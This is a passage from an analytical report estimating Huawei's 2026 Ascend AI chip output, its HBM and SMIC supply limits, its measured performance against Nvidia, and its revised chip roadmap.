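Huawei's revenue suggests a lower total. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), Huawei took in $7.5 billion from AI processors in 2025. That is about $9,300 per chip if it sold 805,000 and about $18,750 if it sold 400,000. Epoch AI considers $20,000 a reasonable price for the newer 950DT, so the revenue fits the smaller number better. However, Huawei may have used many of its chips in its own cloud business, where they would not count as chip sales. A total between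 600,000 and 800,000 seems most likely, but this estimate is uncertain.

### How far the memory stockpile went

China's 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, at 16 GB each, are enough for at most about 1.6 million 910Cs. That limit covers all Chinese chip designers and all years until the stacks run out. Epoch AI estimates how much of this memory Huawei still had at the start of 2026.

It assumes that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei, which makes 10.4 million stacks, or about 166 million GB. From that it subtracts the memory in roughly 300,000 910Bs at 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs at 128 GB each, which Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025. Those chips hold about 97 million GB, but Epoch AI also assumes that only 80% of packages work, so Huawei would have used up about 122 million GB to make them. That leaves 45 million GB. Allowing for packaging losses again, Huawei could make

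$$\frac{45\text{ million GB}}{128\text{ GB}} \times 0.8 \approx 280{,}000$$

more 910Cs.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Huawei had 80% of the stacks, for which there is little direct evidence. With 70%, it could have made only about 150,000 more 910Cs, and with 90%, about 410,000.

The estimate also depends on when Huawei began to draw on the stockpile. Epoch AI subtracts only chips from late 2024 onwards. If every unit that Patel and colleagues count for 2024 and 2025 used memory from the same 13 million stacks, Huawei would have needed about 9.8 million of its 10.4 million stacks by the end of 2025, again allowing for packaging losses, leaving enough for fewer than 60,000 910Cs. That agrees with Patel and colleagues' expectation that foreign HBM would run out around the end of 2025.

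Epoch AI then adds an estimate for smuggled memory. It takes the two firms that Patel and colleagues had accused, treats their revenue above its usual level as sales of smuggled memory, and converts that revenue into memory at $15 per GB. By this estimate, memory smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 910Cs, which brings the total for 2026 to 430,000. A distributor's revenue could rise sharply for other reasons, and Epoch AI itself calls this part highly speculative.

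### The mix for 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million units, halfway between the 1 million and 2 million in McGuire's two cases. To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's arithmetic throughput by that of Nvidia's H100. Either kind of 950 is about 0.5 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's total implies about 0.79 for a 910C. The last column below uses these two ratios.

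| Chip | Units | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Probably Chinese, and probably not HBM | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly from the stockpile | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of that, or 6% at the most favourable end of Epoch AI's range. The 950DTs with Chinese HBM would be about 0.5%.

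If Epoch AI is right about the 950PR's memory, about 990,000 of the 1.5 million units have Chinese logic and Chinese memory, and so contain no foreign dies. That is two-thirds of the units and 57% of the computing power. Three-quarters of those 990,000 are 950PRs, which avoid foreign memory by using a slower kind. Only 240,000 units, 16% of the total, would combine SMIC's logic dies with Chinese HBM, and even those would have been made in factories with many foreign machines.

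Other accounts agree with TrendForce that the 950PR's memory is HBM. They include *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, and Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, published in November. The Tom's Hardware article adds that Huawei does not reveal who makes the memory. If it is HBM and CXMT makes it, Chinese HBM is in far more chips than Epoch AI thinks. If the dies are Korean, the number of chips without foreign parts falls from 990,000 to 240,000.

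Half of Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from a report of what Huawei planned to make. The Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites in support of the total is also about what Huawei expected to ship.

IDC's shipment figures, reported by Baptista and Pan, allow a partial check of the 1.5 million total. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, so it would need to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach that total. An increase that large is possible because Huawei had planned to ship the 950PR at full scale only from the middle of the year.

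The 320,000 950DTs look less likely. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said Huawei was still testing its large 950DT systems and would supply them in volume at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*, a Taiwanese news report from December. Huawei's own cloud business has used the chip at scale since August, so the number made is not tiny. But at the price Huawei quoted in September, 320,000 would bring in about $12 billion, all the AI-chip revenue Huawei expected for the year.

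Even so, Huawei did much better in 2026 than Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had predicted. They wrote that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends that year without more foreign HBM, and that without smuggling it would make fewer than in 2025. They had also judged slower memory unsuitable for leading language models or for serving them at scale. Huawei used slower memory anyway, in a chip meant only for the stage of the work that least needs fast memory.

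Computing power is growing more slowly than the number of chips, because a 950PR does less arithmetic than a 910C. If a 910B counts as half a 910C, Patel and colleagues' 2025 figures come to about 580,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's total for 2026 is about 50% higher, for almost twice as many chips.

### How much HBM China can make

Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei can use Chinese HBM, smuggled HBM or slower memory. CXMT is the only Chinese company close to making HBM in quantity. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that CXMT could process about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, only about 5,000 of them for HBM. It forecasts that HBM capacity will reach about 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028.

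Wang and colleagues assume that about 35% of the HBM dies on a wafer work and that 70% of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. Tom's Hardware's November article gives a similar yield of 20% to 30% for CXMT's newer HBM3E, against about 70% at SK Hynix.

A wafer has room for roughly 500 HBM dies (a round figure, used here for illustration), and each stack needs eight good ones. So 1,000 of CXMT's wafers would produce

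$$1{,}000 \times 500 \times \frac{0.35}{8} \times 0.70 \approx 15{,}000$$

working stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will build the smaller 950DT, with 96 GB in four stacks. After packaging losses, 15,000 stacks would be enough for about 3,000 of those chips, and the 240,000 in Epoch AI's estimate would take about 80,000 wafers. Spread over a year that is 6,500 a month for Huawei alone. CXMT could manage this if it increased its HBM output on schedule, but not at the rate it had reached by the end of 2025.

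Huawei advertises a 950DT with 144 GB of memory. The same total supply would be enough for only 160,000 chips of that version.

Patel and colleagues had reached almost the same number of chips by a different calculation. They expected CXMT to make 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs at eight stacks each. Epoch AI assumes Huawei uses fewer, larger stacks, so it is partly luck that both estimates are near 250,000.

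The November evidence suggests that even 240,000 is optimistic. According to Tom's Hardware, no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT had HBM3E only in risk production, an early run before a process is fully qualified, and expected limited output by the end of the year. In tests the chips performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. Epoch AI's estimate also includes HBM from XMC, a smaller firm in Wuhan, at a tenth of CXMT's output, all of it for Huawei. XMC has been building an HBM line since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed that it has produced anything. Without XMC, the estimate drops by nearly 30,000 chips.

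CXMT also has good commercial reasons to make ordinary memory instead of HBM. Wang and colleagues calculate that ordinary memory gives it more than three times as many bits per wafer, at a much better profit margin, during a worldwide shortage. The prospectus for its stock-market listing doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect CXMT to expand HBM production because they think the government will push it to, and their forecasts for 2027 and 2028 include that pressure. If Beijing pushes less hard than they expect, Huawei will get less memory than they forecast.

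Huawei is also designing its own memory. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* reports that Huawei will present an HBM design with a 4,096-bit data path, twice as wide as the current HBM4 standard's, at a chip conference in early 2027. Huawei will build the stacks by bonding whole wafers together, which allows very dense connections. But Huawei can't remove bad dies before bonding, so each one spoils its stack. If 80% of the dies on each wafer were good, only about a third of five-layer stacks would have no bad die (0.8 to the fifth power). Designers include spare circuits to rescue some of the rest.

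The conference paper is evidence that Huawei can design memory, but Huawei still has to find a factory that can make enough of it. Stan relayed a report that Huawei plans to use mostly Korean HBM in the 960DT, which suggests that it has not found such a factory yet.

Even if CXMT expands as planned, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 with only Chinese HBM, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. In a scenario Epoch AI calls implausible, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers could provide, at a cost of over $40 billion, and still reaches only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

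The HBM shortage gives a state no reason to design a chip instead of copying one, because any accelerator that SMIC made from a copied design would need the same HBM. The shortage also makes smuggled or purchased Nvidia chips more attractive, because they already include the memory.

### Whether SMIC can make enough logic dies

Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's capacity would no longer limit Ascend production by the end of 2025. They estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month on its 7 nm-class and better lines by then, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They wrote that at most 20,000 of these wafers would be enough to make millions of Ascend dies a month, but they must have meant millions a year. A wafer holds only about 80 dies as large as the 910C's, so 20,000 wafers a month would yield 1.6 million dies a month even if every die worked.

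Their broader point still holds for 2026. Epoch AI's figure of 1.07 million 950s would require 2.1 million logic dies, or about 2.7 million allowing for packaging losses. About 140 of these dies fit on a wafer. If a third of them worked, Huawei would need about 4,700 wafers a month, or 8% of the capacity that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have. If only one in ten worked, it would need about 16,000, which SMIC could still supply.

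But SMIC may have less capacity than that. Tom's Hardware's article on Huawei's revenue reports that SMIC wanted to multiply its 7 nm-class and 5 nm-class output by five within two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, so it must have started from about 20,000. If it still had only 20,000, Ascend production at a yield of one in ten would take up four-fifths of its lines, which also have to make phone processors and other firms' AI chips. The article also cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with three months for TSMC on similar processes. On that schedule, any wafer started after April 2026 becomes a chip in 2027, so new machines installed during 2026 barely affect that year's output.

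McGuire suspects that SMIC made few or none of the 910-series dies, because the 950 has less processing power than the 910C. He argues that if SMIC could have made 910C dies in quantity, Huawei would have had little reason to follow the 910C with a weaker chip. Epoch AI attributes the smaller dies to yield, which partly supports him because it means that many of SMIC's large dies were defective. But poor yield does not imply that SMIC made no 910-series dies.

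The number of dies doesn't rule his suspicion out. Suppose that Patel and colleagues are right about how many Ascends Huawei shipped, and treat all the 2024 units as 910Bs with one die each. The units shipped in 2024 and 2025 then contain

$$507{,}000 + 152{,}000 + 2 \times 653{,}000 \approx 2.0\text{ million}$$

dies. Epoch AI's 430,000 910Cs for 2026 add another 860,000, for a total of about 2.8 million. Patel and colleagues estimate that TSMC made more than 2.9 million. TSMC could therefore have made every one of them, but only if Huawei lost almost none in packaging. With Epoch AI's 80% packaging yield, Huawei would have needed about 3.5 million dies, so SMIC would have had to supply some 600,000. If TSMC made only the 2 million that US officials described to CSIS, SMIC's share would be about 1.5 million.

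These inputs are all estimates, and McGuire says the number of 910Bs and 910Cs made entirely in China is unknown. Huawei had the 910B by 2022 or 2023, while McGuire dates the diverted TSMC dies to 2023 and 2024, which suggests that SMIC made at least the earliest ones. His suspicion is probably too strong, but it is a useful warning about the 2024 and 2025 totals. Those totals show that Huawei could design a chip and package it by the hundred thousand, but not that China could manufacture one at that rate.

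The 950 is better evidence of that, since its dies are newer than the TSMC stockpile. Epoch AI and Tom's Hardware both report that SMIC makes them on N+3, though TechInsights has doubts about that process. If the two reports are right, SMIC's newest process can make fairly large dies in the hundreds of thousands, whatever the cost.

### Prices and waiting times in late 2026

By September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan, about $37,000, for a 950DT card. The price had risen 20% to 50% in two months, depending on the contract, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which relays a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Cambricon and two smaller Chinese designers also raised prices. The sources blamed the cost of HBM. The business magazine Inc. Russia put Huawei's increase at 60% and reported that the company cited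 a component shortage.

The 950PR uses the same logic dies as the 950DT but different memory. Its price rose by about 20% in the spring, which Tom's Hardware attributed to demand after the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a model adapted to Huawei's chips. The 950DT's price has probably risen faster, as one would expect if memory were scarcer than logic dies. However, the increases happened months apart, and demand changed a lot in between.

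In October Xu said that Huawei lacked the production capacity to meet demand even in China, and so had no plans yet to expand abroad, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. He also claimed that Ascend already outsold Nvidia in China. Xu has an interest in making demand sound strong. He didn't say whether memory, logic dies or packaging was limiting production.

聯合新聞網 reports that demand for the 950DT jumped after a new round of American export controls in November. Some companies that had switched to Ascend in the previous two months were told to expect delivery in the second half of 2027, about a year after ordering. Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

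The December report also contains one of the few production figures from Huawei itself. Xu said Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 large 910C systems over the past year or so. If each was the standard machine with 384 chips, they hold at least 384,000 910Cs. That is more than Bloomberg's sources expected Huawei to make in 2025, and a little over a third of the roughly one million that Epoch AI's figures imply for 2025 and 2026 together. Huawei has also sold 910Cs in smaller servers, so its total is higher.

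## How well Ascend chips perform: specifications, tests and training runs

The computing power of the 1.5 million chips depends on what each chip can do, and most of the public evidence on that comes from Huawei. Its specifications give the speed a chip would reach if every arithmetic unit were always busy. Its engineers have also published measurements on real models, but Huawei picks the model, the settings and the Nvidia results to compare with. Outside tests are harder to find. The best-known result, that a 910C has 60% of the performance of an Nvidia H100, is usually reported second-hand and without details.

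### Speeds on paper

AI chips can calculate with numbers of different lengths. FP16 uses 16 bits for each number, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. On a chip that supports the shorter formats, each halving of the length roughly doubles the speed, at some cost in accuracy. To compare chips with different formats, American regulators use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed by length:

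$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per number}$$

An H100 does 989 trillion FP16 operations a second or 1,979 trillion FP8 operations, and its TPP is about 15,800 either way.

The table gives speeds in PFLOPS, or thousands of trillions of operations a second. A dash marks a format that the chip lacks or that these comparisons leave out.

| Chip | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
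|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | about 0.4 | – | – | about 6,400 | 64 GB | about 1.6 TB/s |
| 910C | 0.8 | – | – | 12,800 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| 950PR | – | 1 | 2 | 8,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| 950DT | – | 1 | 2 | 8,000 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | – | 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 0.99 | 1.98 | – | 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | – | – | 13.5 | 54,000 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |

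The 950's speeds come from Xu's keynote speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), and the 910C's come from Tom's Hardware. The figures in the 910B row are half the 910C's, because a 910C is two 910B dies in one package. The arithmetic speeds of the H100 and B300 come from Epoch AI, and the Nvidia memory sizes come from Nvidia. Nvidia rates the H100 and H200 at up to 700 watts each, but Huawei's roadmap includes no power figure for any Ascend chip.

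It would take nearly seven 950s to match one B300 in arithmetic speed. The 950DT does much better on memory bandwidth, with more than an H100 and half as much as a B300. According to Epoch AI, the 950PR's closest Nvidia counterpart is the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, a cheaper card without HBM that has the same FP4 speed and memory bandwidth.

These specifications may be too low or too high. *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026), from the Russian publisher Open Systems, reports that industry experts think Huawei may understate its figures to stay below American export thresholds. That would gain Huawei little, since the American guidance of May 2025 makes Ascend chips a legal risk because of who designed them, whatever their speed. McGuire suspects that Ascend chips are less reliable than Nvidia's and may fall short of their stated speeds, but the only measurement he offers as evidence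 is the 60% result.

McGuire, who favours strict export controls, told ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that in 2019 Huawei had designed the most powerful AI chip in the world, with better specifications than Nvidia's V100. He said that "designing chips is not a problem" for the company and blamed its later decline on losing access to TSMC.

### Why the 950 scores lower than the 910C

The 950 is newer than the 910C, but its TPP is only 62.5% as high, mainly because its dies are smaller. Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve yield. The 950 has about 800 mm² of logic in total, 60% of the 910C's roughly 1,330 mm², so TPP per square millimetre is almost the same, at about 10 for the 950 and 9.6 for the 910C.

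A newer process should fit more arithmetic into each square millimetre, so Huawei must have used some of the 950's transistors for other things. Xu listed several of them. The 950 devotes more of its circuits to vector processing, supports more number formats, and can exchange data with other chips at 2 TB/s, 2.5 times the 910C's rate. It also has hardware for a second way of running programs, which makes it easier to write software for the chip.

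For some kinds of work, the step backwards from the 910C to the 950 is smaller than their TPP figures suggest. The 910C has no FP8 arithmetic, so a developer who trains a model on it in FP16 gets at most 0.8 PFLOPS. On a 950, the developer could get 1 PFLOPS by using FP8, if the model trained well at the lower precision. Xu said that Huawei's own 8-bit format, HiF8, comes close to FP16 in precision, which would make the switch easier. FP8 support helps less with serving a finished model, because the 910C can use 8-bit whole numbers (INT8) at about 1.5 PFLOPS.

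### Huawei's own tests of serving a model

Engineers from Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow published a detailed test in June 2025, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They ran DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, on a machine that links 384 Ascend 910 chips and 192 of Huawei's Kunpeng processors. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many smaller networks, or experts, and sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of them.

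They used one group of chips to process prompts and another to generate answers. A shared pool of memory kept the results of earlier prompts so chips didn't have to recalculate them. Any chip could fetch from the pool at the same speed, so the software could send a request to whichever chip was free. To generate answers quickly, they spread the model's experts across as many as 320 dies, with one expert on each. They also converted the model's numbers to INT8 and found that its accuracy on 16 benchmarks was comparable to that of DeepSeek's own service.

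With prompts of about 4,000 tokens, each 910C read 6,688 tokens a second. It wrote 1,943 tokens a second while keeping every user's wait below 50 milliseconds per token. When Zuo and colleagues tightened that limit to 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538 tokens a second. Multiplying output by the wait shows that each chip served about 97 users at once under the looser limit and 8 under the tighter one. An operator who wanted faster answers would therefore need far more chips to serve the same number of users.

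Zuo and colleagues then divided throughput by each chip's rated speed, and got 4.45 tokens a second per TFLOPS (a thousandth of a PFLOPS) for reading and 1.29 for writing. Both figures beat published results for the H100 and for the H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. This is a measure of how fully the software uses a chip, and it doesn't show that a 910C is faster than an H100. The two efficiency figures imply a rated speed of about 1,500 TFLOPS for the 910C, compared with 1,979 for the H100 in FP8. If Zuo and colleagues used that H100 rating, their result shows only that a 910C delivered more than

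$$\frac{1{,}500}{1{,}979} \approx 76\%$$

of an H100's throughput. To match an H100 outright it would have to be 32% more efficient.

The Nvidia results also came from other groups, which used their own software and settings. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis measurements in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. The error in a comparison with another group's published H100 result could therefore be far larger than the gap between the two chips. The 910C figures are more trustworthy, since Zuo and colleagues describe the set-up in detail and customers can use the machine. The figures show a weak chip working well after its maker tuned the whole system for one model.

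### The 60% figure

According to McGuire, the claim that a 910C has 60% of an H100's performance comes from DeepSeek. The technology press was already repeating it in early 2025 as a result for inference. McGuire doesn't give the model, number format, software or number of users, any of which could change the result.

He also states the result in three ways. In one place he says the 910C performs 60% as well as the H100. In another he says the H100 is 60% better, which would put the 910C at 62.5% of the H100's performance. In his appendix he compares the 910C with the H200.

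Which Nvidia chip the 910C was compared with matters much more than whether it scored 60% or 62.5%. The H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic speed, but the H200 has much more memory bandwidth. A 910C has 81% of the TPP of either chip, 96% of the H100's bandwidth and only 67% of the H200's. Generating text depends heavily on bandwidth, so a score of 60% against an H200 would be close to what the specifications predict, and would be little evidence about Huawei's software. The same score against an H100 would mean that the 910C failed to use a good part of its capacity. McGuire treats the shortfall as evidence that Ascend chips underperform their specifications, but that conclusion follows only if the comparison was with an H100.

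The H100 version is more common and probably right. It can be reconciled with the figure of more than 76% that Zuo and colleagues' efficiency results imply, because DeepSeek would have been an outside customer running its model on an unfamiliar chip, while Huawei's own engineers later tuned a 384-chip system for DeepSeek's model. On this evidence, a 910C serving a large model does between 60% and 100% of the work of an H100, depending mostly on how much effort has gone into the software.

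### Training, and the part played by CANN

Training a model demands more of a chip maker than serving one. When a chip fails while serving a model, some users have to wait for another chip to answer. In training, thousands of chips work in step for weeks, and each stage of the calculation needs results from all of them. If each chip failed once in five years, a cluster of 10,000 would lose one about every four and a half hours, and the software would have to detect the failure, replace the chip and resume from a saved copy. A slow link or a badly written routine on a few chips also delays all the others.

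According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, couldn't complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. This is the strongest evidence against Ascend as a training chip, because DeepSeek's engineers are very good and had Huawei's help. But Epoch AI's account is one sentence long and doesn't give the Ascend model, the number of chips or the cause of the failure. Epoch AI blames the immaturity of CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, but unreliable chips or slow links between them could have had the same result.

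Huawei says it has trained large models on its Ascend chips, including Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1, and uses 39 billion of them for each token. If Huawei's account is right, the hardware can support training on that scale, at least for the company that wrote the software. This is of limited use to a state, because most of the laboratories it would want to supply, like DeepSeek, did not write the software. As late as September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, Huawei described tests of the 950DT as good and expected many Chinese developers to begin training on it in 2027.

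Researchers usually write models in a general framework such as PyTorch, and CANN translates them into instructions for Ascend chips. CANN includes a compiler and libraries of fast routines for common operations such as multiplying matrices. Developers have to write any missing routines by hand. Huawei first released CANN in 2018, and Epoch AI still considers it years behind CUDA.

Some of the difficulty came from the chips. Ascends up to the 910C used SIMD, in which one instruction acts on a long block of numbers. This uses silicon efficiently, but the programmer has to arrange the data in neat blocks. Nvidia's chips use SIMT, in which one instruction drives many threads, and each thread can fetch its own data and follow its own branch of the program. Code written for CUDA relies on this, so programmers could not move it to an Ascend unchanged.

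The 950 supports both approaches. It also reads memory in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512, which helps when the data is scattered. Huawei followed Nvidia's programming model by adopting SIMT, but it implemented the model with its own circuits, so the 950 still counts as Huawei's own design. Tom's Hardware suggests that the need to rework software for the new architecture may be one reason existing customers have been slow to adopt large 950 systems.

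In August 2025 Huawei also promised to publish most of CANN's code by the end of the year, and to open the interfaces of its compiler and virtual instruction set. In a press release for a trade show in early 2026, Huawei (2026) said that CANN was fully open source and worked with PyTorch and vLLM, a widely used program for serving models.

Epoch AI thinks CANN could become competitive. Nvidia's software improved because leading AI companies pushed it to its limits and exposed weak points, which Nvidia then fixed. Chinese laboratories have a strong reason to do the same for Huawei because they are short of computing power, and they tend to be more open about their models' designs than American companies are. Xu's 2025 speech describes a similar process from January to April of that year, when customers sent in complaints and suggestions while Huawei's teams worked to make the 910B and 910C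 keep up with demand for DeepSeek's models. That work was all for inference, though, and Huawei will learn much less about what training requires if laboratories keep training on Nvidia chips.

### Linking many weak chips

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips mainly by connecting more of them. CloudMatrix 384, which Zuo and colleagues tested, connects 384 of the 910C chips across 16 racks. Nvidia's comparable system, the NVL72, connects 72 chips in one rack. The totals below use the speeds in the table above and assume the Nvidia system uses B300s.

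| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 with B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Total TPP | 4.9 million | 3.9 million |
| Total memory | 49 TB | 21 TB |
| Total memory bandwidth | 1,230 TB/s | 580 TB/s |
| Link speed per chip, one way | 0.4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |

Huawei's system does about a quarter more arithmetic with more than five times as many chips, and has over twice the memory and bandwidth. Both systems are "non-blocking", meaning every chip can send data at full speed at the same time. Huawei uses copper cables inside each rack and optical links between racks.

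Mixture-of-experts models suit this kind of machine. Their experts are spread over hundreds of chips, so each chip holds and runs only a small part of the model, and its weakness matters less. The chips must exchange many small messages, so link speed matters less than how quickly a chip can send one message after another.

The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is supposed to connect up to 8,192 of the 950DT in 160 cabinets. Xu said it would have 56.8 times as many chips as Nvidia's NVL144 and 6.7 times the computing power. Nvidia has since renamed that system the NVL72, because the old name counted dies and each chip has two. Huawei's system would therefore have 114 times as many chips. Nvidia now rates its VR200 chip at 50 PFLOPS in FP4 for inference, so 72 of them would deliver 3,600 PFLOPS. The SuperPoD's 16,000 PFLOPS would be only about 4.4 times as much.

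Huawei can't build a non-blocking network for 8,192 chips. According to Epoch AI, it connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and 8 groups through a further layer of switches. Neighbouring chips have fast, direct links, but traffic between distant chips takes several steps through shared links that may be congested. The advertised 2 TB/s per chip probably adds both directions together, and it describes how fast a chip can send data into the network, not how fast the data arrives at the other end. Huawei doesn't publish the bandwidth between distant parts of the system, so outsiders can't work out how much of the 8,192 chips' speed a real job would get. In Nvidia's systems, a chip's bandwidth drops ninefold once data leaves the rack, but programmers know exactly where the drop is.

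In July 2026 Huawei showed a working Atlas 950 with 1,024 accelerators. That is the size of one group in Epoch AI's description, within which the links are still fairly short. Tom's Hardware notes that Huawei's website doesn't list the full-size system, although the company says that 950 SuperPoDs are already in large-scale commercial use. The next generation has also become smaller. Xu announced an Atlas 960 with up to 15,488 chips, but the version that Open Systems described in October 2026 has up to 4,096.

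Huawei's own figures for the Atlas 960 give an idea of how much power the links between chips use. 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, reports that 5,500 new optical units, mounted close to the chips, will replace 48,000 conventional optical modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. Spread over 4,096 chips, that is about 134 watts each, nearly a fifth of an H100's total power consumption. The new units also use power, so the conventional modules would have needed more than 134 watts per chip just for communication.

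Using thousands of optical parts also makes failures more likely. Xu admitted that ordinary optical links weren't reliable enough for machines of this size, and said Huawei had made its own 100 times more reliable by detecting faults and switching paths within about 100 nanoseconds. Huawei claims the Atlas 960 will be available 99.8% of the time, which would leave it out of service for about 18 hours a year.

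Analysts disagree about how much performance is lost when many chips work together. McGuire told ChinaTalk that when he worked on the question in government, he and his colleagues assumed no loss, partly because it is hard to model and partly because they expected China to overcome it. He thinks the number of systems Huawei can build matters far more. Epoch AI thinks good engineering could narrow the gap, but that there isn't enough evidence from production use to assume it closes. McGuire's assumption doesn't weaken his conclusion that Huawei is far behind, because it favours Huawei. Epoch AI's approach is better for estimating the performance a buyer would actually get from an Atlas 950.

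More than 20 customers had bought just over 300 of the 910C systems by September 2025, and the total has now passed 1,000. 董 says that the thousand were 950 systems, but City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) and TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) both describe them as 910C systems. A thousand 950 systems, at 1,024 chips each, would also need about a million 950s, several times the number of 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

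### The roadmap after September 2026

Huawei moved up the schedule for its next chips at its annual conference in September 2026, so earlier analyses, including those by McGuire and Epoch AI, rely on outdated dates. The speeds below are in PFLOPS.

| Chip | Date in the 2025 plan | Date in the 2026 plan | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 960DT | Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
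| 960PR | Q4 2027 | Q3 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s |
| 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |
| 980 | – | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s |

The specifications changed along with the dates. The 960PR's FP4 speed is double what Huawei promised in 2025, and the 970's rose from 8 to 14 PFLOPS, while its FP8 speed fell from 4 to 3.6. Huawei seems to be prioritizing very low precision, which helps most with inference. It describes the 980's figures as preliminary. *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributes the earlier dates to faster development.

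Announced release dates are a poor guide to when customers will receive chips. Huawei had scheduled the 950DT for the last quarter of 2026, but if the new plan holds, the 960DT will be on sale before some customers receive the 950DTs they ordered. Both chips need fast memory, so releasing the 960DT early may take memory from the 950DT and add little to total supply.

It is also unclear how Huawei will double its chips' speed each generation. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 on the same process as the 950, and the 970 on one that is only about 20% denser, so most of the improvement would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Larger dies have lower yields, and a fault in a bigger package wastes more good silicon. The FP4 gains are a partial exception, because designers can speed up FP4 by reorganising the arithmetic units, without a matching increase in silicon.

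Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of logic and joins them with dense copper connections. It plans to use the technique first in phone processors, and in Ascend chips only from 2030. Huawei is starting with small chips because large dies are more likely to contain defects. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, only about 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect density. A stack needs two good dies, so about half of the phone stacks would work and only 1% or 2% of the large ones. An accelerator also produces far more heat than a phone chip, and heat is harder to remove from a stack.

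### The gap to Nvidia

McGuire calculated in December 2025 that Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. In the ChinaTalk interview, he had put the ratio at 26 times for the chips the two companies planned to release in 2027. Epoch AI puts the gap at about 7 times in 2026 and 17.5 times in 2027.

The new roadmap cuts these forecasts considerably. Epoch AI's ratio of 17.5 comes from dividing the 35 PFLOPS of Nvidia's VR200 by the 950's 2 PFLOPS. If the 960DT arrives on time with 4 PFLOPS, the ratio falls to about 9, and against the 960PR it falls to about 4.4. Using Nvidia's higher figure of 50 PFLOPS for inference, the ratios are 12.5 for the 960DT and about 6 for the 960PR. Nvidia's schedule has slipped too, with systems using its even faster Rubin Ultra chip reportedly delayed to 2028. The VR200's memory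 bandwidth of 22 TB/s is only 2.3 times the 960DT's.

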